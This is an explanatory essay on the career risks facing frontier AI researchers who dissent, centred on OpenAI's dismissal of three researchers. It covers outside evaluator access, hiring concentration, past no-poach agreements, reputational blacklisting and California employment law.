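A colleague trying to stay out of trouble has at least four things to worry about: criticizing OpenAI in public, messaging an evaluator on Signal, showing a safety proposal to an outsider, and opening an email meant for someone else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each normally carries a 1 percent risk of dismissal, but OpenAI has started punishing one of them and raised its risk to 10 percent. If OpenAI says which one, she can stop doing it, and her total risk falls from roughly 13 percent to 3 percent.

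If OpenAI doesn't say, and all four seem equally likely, she has to assign each a risk of 3.25 percent. Giving up one of them leaves her with a total risk of almost 10 percent. To get back to 3 percent or less, she has to give up all four, including the three that OpenAI never meant to discourage. Talking to an evaluator would probably be among the first things she gave up, because it brings her little personal benefit.

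The effect on colleagues is the same whether or not the dismissals were justified. Even if OpenAI has proof that the three leaked secrets, their colleagues haven't seen it, so they can't use it to work out what is still safe to discuss. Staff know there was a leak investigation and could reasonably conclude that they should keep company secrets to themselves. That rule is less helpful to someone whose job is to discuss sensitive incidents with outside investigators.

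Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues said they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute and was relaying private remarks, but he is also someone they might confide in. The newsletter thezvi reprints a post in which Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee, accused the company of giving "vague explanations" and waiting for people to forget. The newsletter found no comment from current employees, who may have been afraid, known too little to comment, or been told not to discuss a personnel matter.

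### Why OpenAI might say so little

An employer can have good reasons to keep quiet about a dismissal. Publishing accusations against named people invades their privacy and risks a defamation suit if the accusations are wrong. Anything the company says could also become evidence in a wrongful termination claim. In a leak case, a full explanation might reveal the secret the company was trying to protect. thezvi accepts that there are such legal, ethical and practical obstacles, and suggests that OpenAI may have learned from the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says the company told him exactly what he had done, which made OpenAI look worse.

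Privacy is a weaker reason for not telling the researchers themselves. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns. A company lawyer might advise against it, because a written reason is easier to challenge in court than a vague one, and an at-will employer usually doesn't have to give a reason. But this caution protects the employer and harms the people it has accused, who can't rebut an unspecified charge, including when a future employer asks about it.

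### Congress and the new evaluators

On the day the news broke, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, promised to demand answers. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The deadline was 13 November. The letter couldn't compel OpenAI to answer, and the company does not appear to have published a reply by the end of November. None of the three researchers appears to have sued.

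The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on 16 November the company announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment was narrower in scope than METR had proposed, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasted the terms with the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September.

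The three had asked for rules on outside contact, and the agreements also set some, though not the ones they had hoped for. Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. No assessor can read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation had no standards yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to more employees.

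Rules like these make accidental violations less likely. They also mean that an employee who isn't on the list can't take a concern to Apollo's team without OpenAI finding out, which a frightened employee would want to avoid. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it has a formal attestation from OpenAI or its own independent proof, although if OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI refused.

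In October, Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. So Anthropic shares OpenAI's concern about protecting model designs. But Anthropic's employees can assume they may talk to METR about anything outside the listed categories, whereas OpenAI's employees must first find out whether a conversation is allowed.

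Korbak, Wang and Balesni all publicly criticized OpenAI's new program in November. Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company, he watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. He said nobody had a good answer. At the end of the month, thezvi still identified the three as former OpenAI researchers, and none of them appears to have announced a new job.

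## How few employers are there for frontier AI researchers, and why does the number matter?

Korbak, Wang and Balesni can apply to four other frontier developers if they want to continue the kind of work they did at OpenAI, or to hundreds of employers if they are willing to do something else. How much a dismissal hurts a researcher depends heavily on which count applies.

### Two ways to count

The narrow count includes five employers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Epoch AI describes them as five of the world's top developers, so the list isn't meant to be complete, but its *Leading AI companies* also attributes the most powerful systems to "a handful of companies and research labs". The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey of frontier staff adds Microsoft AI, for a total of six.

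The number of employers is small largely because training is expensive. When the Institute for New Economic Thinking analyzed the market for large AI models, training one already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and many projections put the price at a billion or more within a few years. A developer pays this before the model has any customers, and pays the same amount whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million do, which favors companies with many users or very patient investors.

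A researcher who leaves this group loses access to a large amount of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of computing power, and Anthropic probably had more than a million. Still, the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it, according to Epoch AI, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are not on the narrow list, though they rent capacity to companies that are.

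The wider count includes those three companies, AI startups, evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and universities. People there can do important research, but they usually can't study the most capable models before release or change how a developer trains them. Evaluators sometimes get early access to such a model, but the developer sets the terms.

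Industry also pays top AI researchers far more than universities do. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. In 2021, researchers at the 99th percentile of pay in their sector earned $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in universities (in 2015 dollars). The industry figure leaves out unexercised stock options, so the gap was probably larger. But "industry" here means every employer except universities, so the data don't isolate what frontier developers pay, and they end before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

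In the same data, returning to a university appears to get harder with time. Three years after moving to industry, researchers published about 64 percent fewer papers than expected from the trend among colleagues who moved between universities. Someone who has spent five years on unpublished work at a frontier developer may have little recent research to show a hiring committee. About 70 percent of those who left for industry stayed there for the next five years, although the figures don't show how many wanted to go back.

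### How economists measure concentration

A labor market is concentrated when a few employers do most of the hiring in an occupation. Concentration matters because it can give those employers monopsony power, the power to worsen pay or conditions without losing their workers. If a company cuts pay by 10 percent and only 20 percent of its staff leave, it has a good deal of this power. In a perfectly competitive market, all of its staff would leave. Freedom to criticize the employer is a working condition, so a company with monopsony power could restrict it and keep most of its researchers.

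The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each employer's percentage share of hiring. A single employer gives 100², or 10,000, and five equal employers give 5 × 20², or 2,000. If two of the five did 35 percent of the hiring each and the other three did 10 percent each, the index would rise to 2 × 35² + 3 × 10², or 2,750, because squaring gives extra weight to large employers.

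For a given number of employers, the index is lowest when their shares are equal. The index for the narrow market is therefore at least 2,000, even though nobody outside the companies knows the real shares. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023.

The wider count gives a very different result. If the five frontier developers do only half of the relevant hiring, at 10 percent each, and fifty other employers do 1 percent each, the index is 5 × 10² + 50 × 1² = 550, which is low.

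The index can also be read as a probability. *Employer Concentration and Outside Options* (Schubert, Stansbury and Taska, 2024) cites a model by Jarosch, Nimczik and Sorkin in which workers come across vacancies at random, and the index divided by 10,000 is the chance that a worker meets the same company twice in a row. A company doesn't compete with its own vacancies, so a worker at a large one has fewer real alternatives. For a fired dissenter, another vacancy at the company that fired her is useless. On average, she would come across such a vacancy 20 percent of the time with five equal employers, and 5.5 percent of the time in the wider market.

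### What concentration does to pay

In *Labor Market Concentration*, Azar, Marinescu and Steinbaum (2022) used 2010–2013 vacancies on CareerBuilder, a large job site, to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for 26 occupations in local areas across the United States. The average was 3,157, equivalent to about three employers with equal shares of the vacancies. Posted wages were 5 percent lower in a market at the 75th percentile of concentration than in one at the 25th.

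That comparison could mislead, because an unproductive local economy may have both few employers and low wages. To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers used only the changes in concentration predicted by the number of employers hiring for the same occupation elsewhere in the country. The estimate rose to 17 percent. They accept that this method may not remove every other influence. Only about a fifth of the vacancies stated a wage.

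By these standards, a market with five employers isn't unusual. *Concentration in US Labor Markets* (Azar, Marinescu and colleagues, 2020) found that 60 percent of US labor markets had an index above 2,500, the equivalent of fewer than four equal employers. These markets held only 20 percent of employment, because the most concentrated ones tend to be small. But a nurse who falls out with the only hospital in her town can move to another town and use the same skills at a different hospital. A frontier AI researcher can't find more employers by moving within the country, because there are only five nationwide.

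Employer concentration lowers wages more when workers can't easily change occupation. Schubert and colleagues studied more than 100,000 local labor markets and used 16 million resumes to see which occupations people move between. To isolate the effect of concentration, they relied on large companies' national hiring waves, which change a company's share of local hiring for reasons unrelated to the local economy. An increase in concentration from the median to the 95th percentile lowered wages by about 10 percent in occupations that people seldom leave for another, such as nursing, and by about 3 percent in occupations that are easy to leave, such as bank telling.

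A frontier researcher can leave her job as easily as the bank teller, since thousands of companies want people who understand machine learning. But if she wants to work on the most capable models, or to keep her present pay, she is more like the nurse. The narrow count of employers applies to a dissenter who cares about those things, and the wider count to one who mainly needs a good job.

None of this research covered AI researchers. The nearest occupation in the CareerBuilder data is computer support specialist. Nobody appears to have published a concentration index for frontier AI research, and the public data would not support a good one. Epoch AI archives job postings from Anthropic and OpenAI every day, but those are only two of the five companies, and Epoch AI warns that one posting may lead to ten hires or none.

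The closest evidence comes from Akcigit and colleagues, who found that after 2017 the share of AI researchers under 40 who left universities each year for large, established companies rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while the share who left for other employers stayed flat. This suggests growing concentration, but it is weak evidence about frontier employers, because the study defined an established company as one at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, are too young to qualify.

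Employers can have monopsony power even over researchers who earn millions, because economists judge underpayment by comparing a worker's pay with the value of what she produces. For a dissenter, the more important comparison is between her pay and what she would earn elsewhere, because high pay at the frontier means she loses more if she can no longer work there.

### If every employer can refuse

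Having few employers hurts a dissenter most directly by raising the chance that all of them turn her down. If each of N employers would independently refuse her with probability r because of her reputation as a dissenter, the chance that they all refuse is r^N. When r is 0.5, that chance is about 6 percent with four employers and about one in a million with twenty.

If employers decide independently, even four of them give her a lot of protection. How much depends on r, the chance that any one of them refuses her, and on how many need her particular skill. If her case is notorious and r is 0.8, the chance that all four refuse rises to 41 percent. If r is 0.5 but only two of the four need her skill, she has a 25 percent chance of getting no offer.

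Independence is the weak point of this calculation. Several employers may read the same news story about her, share the same fear of leaks, or hear the same account from a former colleague, and so reach the same decision. (How such accounts travel is a subject of its own.) A simple way to include this is to suppose that with probability c the employers all follow a single verdict, and that otherwise they decide separately. The chance that they all refuse is then

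c × r + (1 − c) × r^N

With r at 0.5, the results are:

| Employers | Separate decisions (c = 0) | Somewhat linked (c = 0.2) | One shared verdict (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 15% | 50% |
| 20 | about one in a million | 10% | 50% |

Even a modest link between employers' hiring decisions removes most of the advantage of having many employers. A researcher with 20 possible employers whose decisions are somewhat linked is worse off than one with four employers that decide independently. Adding more frontier developers would therefore help a dissenter less if they all relied on the same gossip.

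The link between developers' decisions also affects a researcher's expected financial loss. Suppose that exclusion from all four remaining frontier developers would cost her $5 million over the rest of her career. Her expected loss is about $310,000 if they decide independently, $750,000 if their decisions are somewhat linked, and $2.5 million if they all make the same decision. These amounts belong in the L term of the earlier formula, which covers the lasting loss after a dismissal.

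Schubert and colleagues note that a small number of firms can also make explicit collusion easier. Among five companies there are only 10 pairs, so a handful of executives could reach an understanding over a few phone calls. Among twenty there are 190, and it would be much harder to hold them all to the agreement or keep it secret.

### When technology companies agreed not to recruit

Silicon Valley companies have made agreements to limit recruiting from each other. In September 2010, the US Justice Department sued and settled with Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to "cold call" each other's employees with job offers. Apple had an agreement with Adobe by May 2005, with Google by 2006 and with Pixar by April 2007. Google promised Intuit in June 2007 not to approach its staff, and had an agreement with Intel by September of that year. A later Justice Department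 settlement covered a similar agreement between Pixar and Lucasfilm.

According to the 2010 complaint, senior executives made and managed the agreements, and companies kept internal "Do Not Call" lists. The companies also enforced the agreements. Gibson's slides on the case include an email exchange in which Apple's Steve Jobs complained to Google's Eric Schmidt about a recruiter. Schmidt apologized and said the person who had contacted an Apple employee would be "terminated within the hour", and Jobs replied with a smiley face.

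The companies admitted no wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in eWeek's *Google, Apple, Others Lift No Poaching Ban*, Google said it had dropped its policy in late 2009 after the Justice Department raised concerns, and that there was no evidence the policy had "hindered hiring or affected wages".

Gibson (2024), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, disputes the claim about wages. He used salary reports from Glassdoor to compare how pay changed at the colluding companies and at others around the time of the government's investigation. He estimates that the agreements cut salaries at the colluding companies by 5.6 percent and also reduced stock bonuses and job satisfaction. The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* puts the loss at around $28,000 per worker over five years and at least $3.1 billion in total. The companies paid $435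 million in damages, about 14 percent of that estimate.

The case shows that rival technology companies can restrict competition for staff for years without most of those staff knowing, but not that they blacklisted anyone. The complaint alleged only a ban on cold calls, and a fired researcher could still apply for jobs herself. Such a ban would hurt her more before she spoke up, because she would have fewer offers and know less about what she could earn elsewhere. The six companies were also far from a complete cartel, since the complaint described agreements between only five of the 15 possible pairs, all involving Apple or Google.

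There is no public evidence of a similar agreement among frontier developers today. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (under its newer name, SpaceXAI) in September 2026, but they allege an illegal agreement to slow AI development. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a complaint about the value of paid subscriptions, with no claim about hiring. The complaint relies mainly on the chief executives' public statements of support for Dario Amodei's essay on 12 September, which are weak evidence of a secret deal.

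OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. He said the companies didn't need an antitrust exemption for these talks. Two senators have nevertheless proposed a narrow one, which would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. The proposal doesn't cover information about job applicants.

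The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, since the earlier agreements became public through a government investigation. Researchers keep moving between these companies, some for very high pay, which is a stronger reason to doubt that a general pact exists.

### Companies that need researchers

Competition for researchers could protect dissenters, because a company under heavy pressure to hire has a strong reason to overlook an applicant's quarrel with a previous employer. Mint's *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* reported in March 2026 that researchers with competing offers had been able to get pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's growth plan for 2026 meant hiring about 12 people a day across research, engineering, sales and product development, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*.

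A rival lab might welcome a researcher who has quarreled with their employer. According to Mint, Anthropic has a reputation as a haven for researchers who worry about the downsides of powerful AI. After OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings, Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware in its robotics division, resigned on principle. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, left OpenAI for Anthropic around the same time and praised Anthropic's values.

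Schwarzer's move shows that a senior researcher can switch to a competitor quickly, but it is weak evidence of what happens to dissenters. His announcement also mentioned former colleagues and a return to hands-on research, and it didn't accuse OpenAI of anything. He left by choice with a job waiting. A hiring manager would probably scrutinize someone more closely if her last employer had accused her of mishandling secrets. Anthropic's reputation also wouldn't help a researcher who had fallen out with the company.

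Dissenters have also created employers. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they felt it was rushing toward a commercial product without putting safety first, so one of the five frontier developers exists because of a disagreement like those described here. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, has since co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and its former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, has founded Thinking Machines Lab. The recruitment firm Odgers says Thinking Machines Lab had $2 billion in funding and a $10 billion valuation.

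Few researchers could raise such sums, although a founder who does can hire others. Few senior people have moved so far. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, could confirm only about five to nine people at Thinking Machines who had held senior roles at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It expects such moves to be slowed by pressure to stay at the frontier developers and by garden leave, a paid period in which a departing employee may not start at a competitor.

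Employers' fear of losing staff may protect dissenters who never look for another job. Wiblin argues that AI companies are scared their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit talent. If dismissing one critic might lead ten colleagues to resign, a company must consider the cost of replacing all eleven. The small number of competitors adds to this fear, because a researcher who leaves may well strengthen a direct rival.

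That argument fits some of what happened in autumn 2026. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported on 2 October that elite researchers were leading a revolt at their companies. But OpenAI had fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni the day before. Either it expected few colleagues to follow them out, or it considered the alleged breach serious enough to take the risk. The more a company wants to keep someone, the more its fear of losing talent protects them, but it may not want to keep everyone who is good at their job.

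High bids also increase how much a researcher can lose if frontier developers won't hire her. Suppose she earns $1 million a year at a frontier developer and could earn $300,000 at an evaluator. If competition doubles frontier pay and the evaluator can't match the increase, her annual loss from having to move to the evaluator rises from $700,000 to $1.7 million. A bidding war therefore makes dissent safer for her if another frontier developer would hire her, but riskier if none would.

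### Do safety researchers benefit as much?

The people most likely to object to a company's safety practices are often those who work on safety, and they may have less bargaining power than colleagues who make the models more capable. A rival can turn better training methods into a better product almost immediately, but it gains from a safety researcher only if it wants to know about the problems she finds, some of which might delay a release. There is little direct evidence of this difference in bargaining power, because reports of enormous pay offers don't usually separate the two groups.

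A rival may also worry that someone who criticized her last employer's safety practices will criticize its own. It has less reason to worry about a capabilities researcher who quarreled with her manager about computing time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all four remaining developers want the capabilities researcher's skills and each would refuse her with probability 0.3. The chance that all four would refuse her is less than 1 percent. If only three have a suitable team for the safety researcher and each would refuse her with probability 0.5, her chance of getting no offer is 12.5 percent. Modest differences in demand and reputation would make the safety researcher about 15 times as likely to be shut out.

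Demand for safety work may be growing, however. In September 2026, Amodei called for evaluators with permanent, employee-level access to frontier developers, and Altman backed the idea. Companies that let such evaluators in will need staff who can work with them and fix the problems they find. Far fewer people have built a safety case for a model than can improve a model's coding ability.

Safety researchers also have better alternatives in the wider market. Government institutes and evaluators, where Wang and Balesni worked before OpenAI, need people who know how frontier developers work. These jobs would probably pay much less, but a researcher could continue much of the same work, which matters a lot to someone who chose the field out of concern about AI.

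These employers aren't fully independent of the frontier developers. An evaluator needs a developer's permission to test its unreleased models and might hesitate to hire someone whom that developer had just fired. Refusing could then hurt a researcher's prospects in the wider market as well as the narrow one. One case is weak evidence against this. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt even though, by Balesni's account, OpenAI's investigators had suspected him of leaking, and OpenAI still announced an agreement with METR in November.

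## How can a reputation for disloyalty follow a researcher to the next employer?

Whether rival developers reach the same verdict on a dissenter depends on what each hears about her and from whom. The formal reference is usually the least informative source. Many employers confirm only a former worker's dates of employment, her job title and whether they would rehire her, according to *Job References in California*, a page by the law firm Work Lawyers. A plain "no" on rehiring can still do a lot of damage, because it leaves the listener to imagine the reason.

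A hiring manager can seek a back-channel reference by informally asking people the candidate did not name. This is easy in frontier AI, where staff move between a few companies and keep their friends. Jan Leike and John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, as The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* recounts, and Tim Brooks went to Google DeepMind. Nothing suggests that any of them has spoken ill of a former colleague, but a manager at either company could ask a coworker who came from OpenAI about an applicant from there. OODA Loop's *The OpenAI Talent Exodus Gives Rivals an Opening* (2024) quotes a former OpenAI employee at a rival company whose friends had been asking about jobs there. Another former employee, by then an academic, would talk only anonymously for fear of harming collaborations with the industry.

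These connections can help a dissenter too. A former colleague who thinks she was fired unfairly can tell the hiring manager, who may trust the colleague more than the company. The private dinners and group chats where staff of several companies talked in September 2026 could spread good or bad opinions of her. A researcher with many friends in the industry therefore has less to fear from back-channel references than one who is new or disliked.

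Gossip about an investigation tends to leave out how it ended. Hersch and Viscusi (2026), in *Employment Harm from Disclosure of Investigations of Workplace Misconduct and Sexual Harassment*, point out that witnesses know whom the company is investigating and why, but nobody tells them the conclusion. OpenAI's security team questioned people besides the three researchers the company fired in October 2026. Colleagues may remember those people as suspects even if they were cleared.

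Press coverage probably does the most to make employers' decisions alike, because it reaches all of them at once. In April 2024, Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* named Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, but said it was not clear what information they had allegedly leaked. In October 2026, The Indian Express reported that OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Anyone who searches for their names will find the accusation and their denials, but nothing that settles the matter.

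### What a hiring manager infers

A researcher who warns an outside evaluator about a danger and one who chats carelessly about a new training method can both be fired for "mishandling sensitive information". A hiring manager elsewhere can't tell the two cases apart from that description, and may prefer another applicant even without believing that this one was probably careless.

A hiring manager has a legitimate reason to worry about disloyalty. A training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop may fit into a single message, and the company can't take it back once a rival has read it. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so tolerating careless staff can weaken the company's position in court. And if a new hire brings secrets from her last employer, that employer may sue.

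Here is how a small suspicion can decide the matter, using invented numbers. The manager thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the applicant really was careless. He believes that a careless researcher has a 10 percent chance of causing a serious leak and a careful one 0.5 percent, and that such a leak would cost $100 million. Her chance of causing one is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2.4%

The next candidate has a clean record and the manager believes he is careful, so his chance is 0.5 percent, which is 1.9 percentage points lower than the applicant's. Hiring her instead would cost the company $1.9 million more on average. To get the job, she has to be worth at least that much more to the company than he is, even though the manager thinks she is four times as likely to have done nothing careless as to have done something careless.

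A stated reason that he can check would change this a lot. Suppose her old employer gave her a letter identifying the message it objected to, and she can show him the message without revealing a secret. Suppose also that 80 percent of principled objectors could produce such evidence, but only 8 percent of careless leakers could. The evidence would then reduce the odds that she was careless from 1:4 to 1:40, a probability of about 2.4 percent. She would now have to be worth only about $230,000 more than her competitor, and a slightly better research record might make up that difference.

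If every employer wrote such letters, an applicant without one would look worse than before. With the same numbers, the manager's suspicion would rise to 53 percent and the required advantage to $5.1 million. But Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing when it fired him. A manager who knows that an employer never gives written reasons should infer nothing from a missing letter. Someone who resigns is better off because she can publish her reason the day she leaves, before anyone accuses her.

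The required advantage also depends on what she could see in the job. If the worst leak she could cause would cost $10 million, the required advantage at a 20 percent suspicion is only $190,000. A developer could therefore hire her for work that doesn't involve its most valuable secrets, although that might exclude her from the research she is best at.

Managers may be more cautious than this arithmetic implies, because they are more likely to be questioned about hiring someone who leaks than about rejecting an excellent researcher. Evidence that a researcher was careful with secrets also won't help with a manager who doesn't want a critic on his team, since it confirms that she objected.

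### How employers treat applicants with a record

The most convincing way to study hiring discrimination is to send real employers fictitious applications that differ in one detail and count the replies. Nobody appears to have done this for whistleblowers. The method would hardly work at frontier developers, where a manager could check with a few messages whether an impressive researcher existed. Hersch and Viscusi ruled it out for their own subject because real applicants would not mention a misconduct investigation on a résumé.

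The field experiments closest to this question concern union supporters, whom employers might also expect to cause trouble. In *Management Opposition, Strikes and Union Threat*, Nuess (2023) sent out 13,000 fictitious job applications in Germany, some of which revealed that the applicant belonged to a union. Union members were 15 percent less likely to be invited to an interview, and this result held in all four waves of the experiment. Discrimination was strongest at large firms and in sectors with many union members.

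In *Blacklist or Short List*, Kreisberg and Wilmers (2022) ran the same test for entry-level US jobs that don't require a degree and found no difference in callbacks between union supporters and other applicants. They suggest that employers no longer screened for supporters because American unions had become so weak. If employers screen when they expect trouble, frontier developers had more reason to do so in autumn 2026, when their staff were organizing, than a few years earlier. Results from ordinary jobs are weak evidence about frontier developers, though, because an employer with hundreds of similar applicants loses almost nothing by rejecting one, while a developer may know of only a handful of people with a particular skill.

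The research on whistleblowers relies on hypothetical candidates. In *Stuck between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Braun, Fisher and colleagues (2021) asked accounting professionals to rate a job candidate before and after learning that the person had been a whistleblower. Learning this made them less willing to recommend a strong candidate. But they were harshest on a candidate who had discovered wrongdoing and not reported it even internally. If a superior had ignored an internal report, they preferred a candidate who then went outside the organization to one who let the matter drop.

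Accountants have a professional duty to report wrongdoing, so they may judge silence more severely than managers at AI companies would. The comparison also does little to help a dissenter, because the hiring manager sees the trouble her objection caused but usually can't tell which other applicants kept quiet at their last job, or what harm their silence did.

For someone whose employer has accused her of misconduct, Hersch and Viscusi's experiment is closer. In July 2024 they asked 3,568 employed American adults to imagine a vacancy in their own workgroup. The applicants were all qualified and differed only in whether a previous employer had investigated them, and with what result. Participants rated how strongly they opposed calling an applicant back, from 0 to 100. For general misconduct, the average ratings were:

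| Applicant's record | Opposition to a callback |
|---|---|
| No allegations | 4.1 |
| Investigated and cleared | 12.1 |
| Investigated, insufficient evidence | 40.0 |
| Investigated and suspended | 82.7 |

These averages include only participants who rated all four kinds of applicant and did not oppose the unblemished one more than the suspended one. About 17 percent failed that test, some apparently because they read the scale backward. Including everyone who failed narrows the gaps but leaves the order unchanged. Participants with a role in hiring were no more forgiving, giving the cleared applicant 14.1, compared with 9.3 from those without one.

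Participants were not choosing real colleagues, the descriptions did not say what the applicant had allegedly done, and dismissal was not one of the categories. A fired researcher who denies the charge might get a rating between the last two, depending on whom the manager believes. The jump from 12 to 40 is the most relevant result for her because it shows how much an unresolved accusation hurts an applicant compared with a resolved one.

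Suspicion can also spread to people who haven't been accused. Hersch and Viscusi cite work by Pontikes, Negro and Rao, which found that the 1950s Hollywood blacklist hurt the careers of the writers, actors and directors on it, and also of associates who were not. If something similar happened in AI, researchers might avoid vouching for a known dissenter or writing papers with her, and she would lose favorable back-channel references.

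Some of the most pessimistic claims are hard to assess. *Whistleblowers Need Not Apply* (Eisenstadt and Pacella, 2018), a law article that calls for better protection of job applicants, opens with studies in which most whistleblowers never work in their field again. That result depends heavily on how researchers found their whistleblowers, since people whose employers quietly fixed the problem seldom become known as whistleblowers. *Resistance Will Be Futile* (2020) argues instead that the stigma can be temporary and depends on the people around the whistleblower, but it is based on two cases.

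### What the law forbids and permits

Most of the relevant American companies are in California, where section 1050 of the Labor Code makes it a crime for an employer to stop a former employee from getting a job by misrepresentation. The law applies whether the employee resigned or was fired. Under section 1054, she can sue for three times her losses without waiting for a criminal conviction.

To win a claim under the California statute, a researcher must show that her old employer knowingly told a prospective employer something false, intended to keep her out of a job and caused her harm, according to *Former Employer Preventing Subsequent Employment by Representation Lying Defense Lawyer*, a page by Nakase Wade, a law firm that represents only employers. The statute does not cover a manager who sincerely but wrongly believes that she leaked a secret. It also does not cover a manager who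 lies about her to another team in the same company, because a California court held in 1982 that it applies only to statements to other employers, as Nakase Law Firm's *Former employer sabotaging new job* explains.

Section 1053 lets an employer truthfully state why someone left when specifically asked. Volunteering that information is by itself prima facie evidence of a violation, meaning it is enough to establish one unless the employer rebuts it. So is giving a reference with a hidden mark or signal that means something different from its words. An executive who phones rivals to warn them about a dissenter therefore takes a larger legal risk than one who answers a rival's question.

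A researcher can also sue for defamation if someone harms her reputation with a false statement of fact. But Section 47 of the California Civil Code gives employers a privilege that protects them from liability for references about job performance or qualifications, even if a statement turns out to be wrong. The privilege applies if a prospective employer asked for the reference and the former employer relied on credible evidence and acted without malice. Malice here means, roughly, ill will or a lack of reasonable grounds for believing the statement. The section also allows an employer to answer whether it would rehire her.

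The privilege does not cover remarks about an applicant's speech or activities that the constitution or another law protects. A manager who tells a rival company that a researcher reported her employer to a regulator could lose the privilege. But the researcher could win a defamation case only if the statement were false, and in this example it is true.

An employer can also get into trouble for giving too generous a reference. The law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) describes a school district that praised a former employee's work with children and did not mention his sexual misconduct. A child he molested at his next job was able to sue the district. Because praise and criticism can both create liability, it makes sense for a company to confirm only dates and a job title. But then it won't correct gossip about a researcher who did nothing wrong.

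Some application forms ask the applicant to release former employers from liability for what they disclose. The California Department of Industrial Relations (1994) warned in an opinion that this wording may be misleading, because Californians cannot waive the benefit of a law that serves a public purpose.

Section 1050 covers the old employer's conduct, and the new employer faces fewer restrictions. Three of the four federal whistleblower statutes that Eisenstadt and Pacella examined don't protect applicants from prejudice by a future employer, according to *Are Whistleblowers in Legal Danger?*, the Fox School of Business' summary of their work. The California Labor Commissioner's Office (2017) says it enforces a provision that covers refusals to hire over lawful conduct outside working hours and away from the workplace, but only if that conduct asserts "recognized constitutional rights".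 A post written at home might qualify, but a memo circulated in the office would not. In Britain, the charity Protect notes in *Job Applicants* that only applicants to the National Health Service have protection if an employer rejects them for past whistleblowing.

### Why a silent refusal is hard to prove

Patricia Marshall, who had worked for a publisher of legal directories, won a verdict under section 1050 because she had unusually good evidence. In 1975 another company was ready to hire her until its manager, Jill Boxley, called her former boss, William Brown. Boxley then wrote to Marshall, rejecting her because of Brown's report and summarizing what he had said. A former manager testified that Brown had once told him to "shoot them down in flames" when giving references. The jury found that Brown had misrepresented and slandered Marshall. In *Marshall v. Brown* (1983), more than seven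 years after the rejection, the California Court of Appeal upheld an order for a new trial on damages.

Without Boxley's letter, Marshall might never have known that she had a case. A rejected researcher is unlikely to get such a letter, since a company gains nothing by sending one. Even if she learns that a manager asked around, the damaging remark may have come from a former colleague speaking for himself. According to Nakase Wade, section 1050 makes her old employer responsible for an ordinary employee's remark only if the employer knowingly caused or permitted it. She can therefore do least about this kind of inquiry, which is likely to influence her next employer most.

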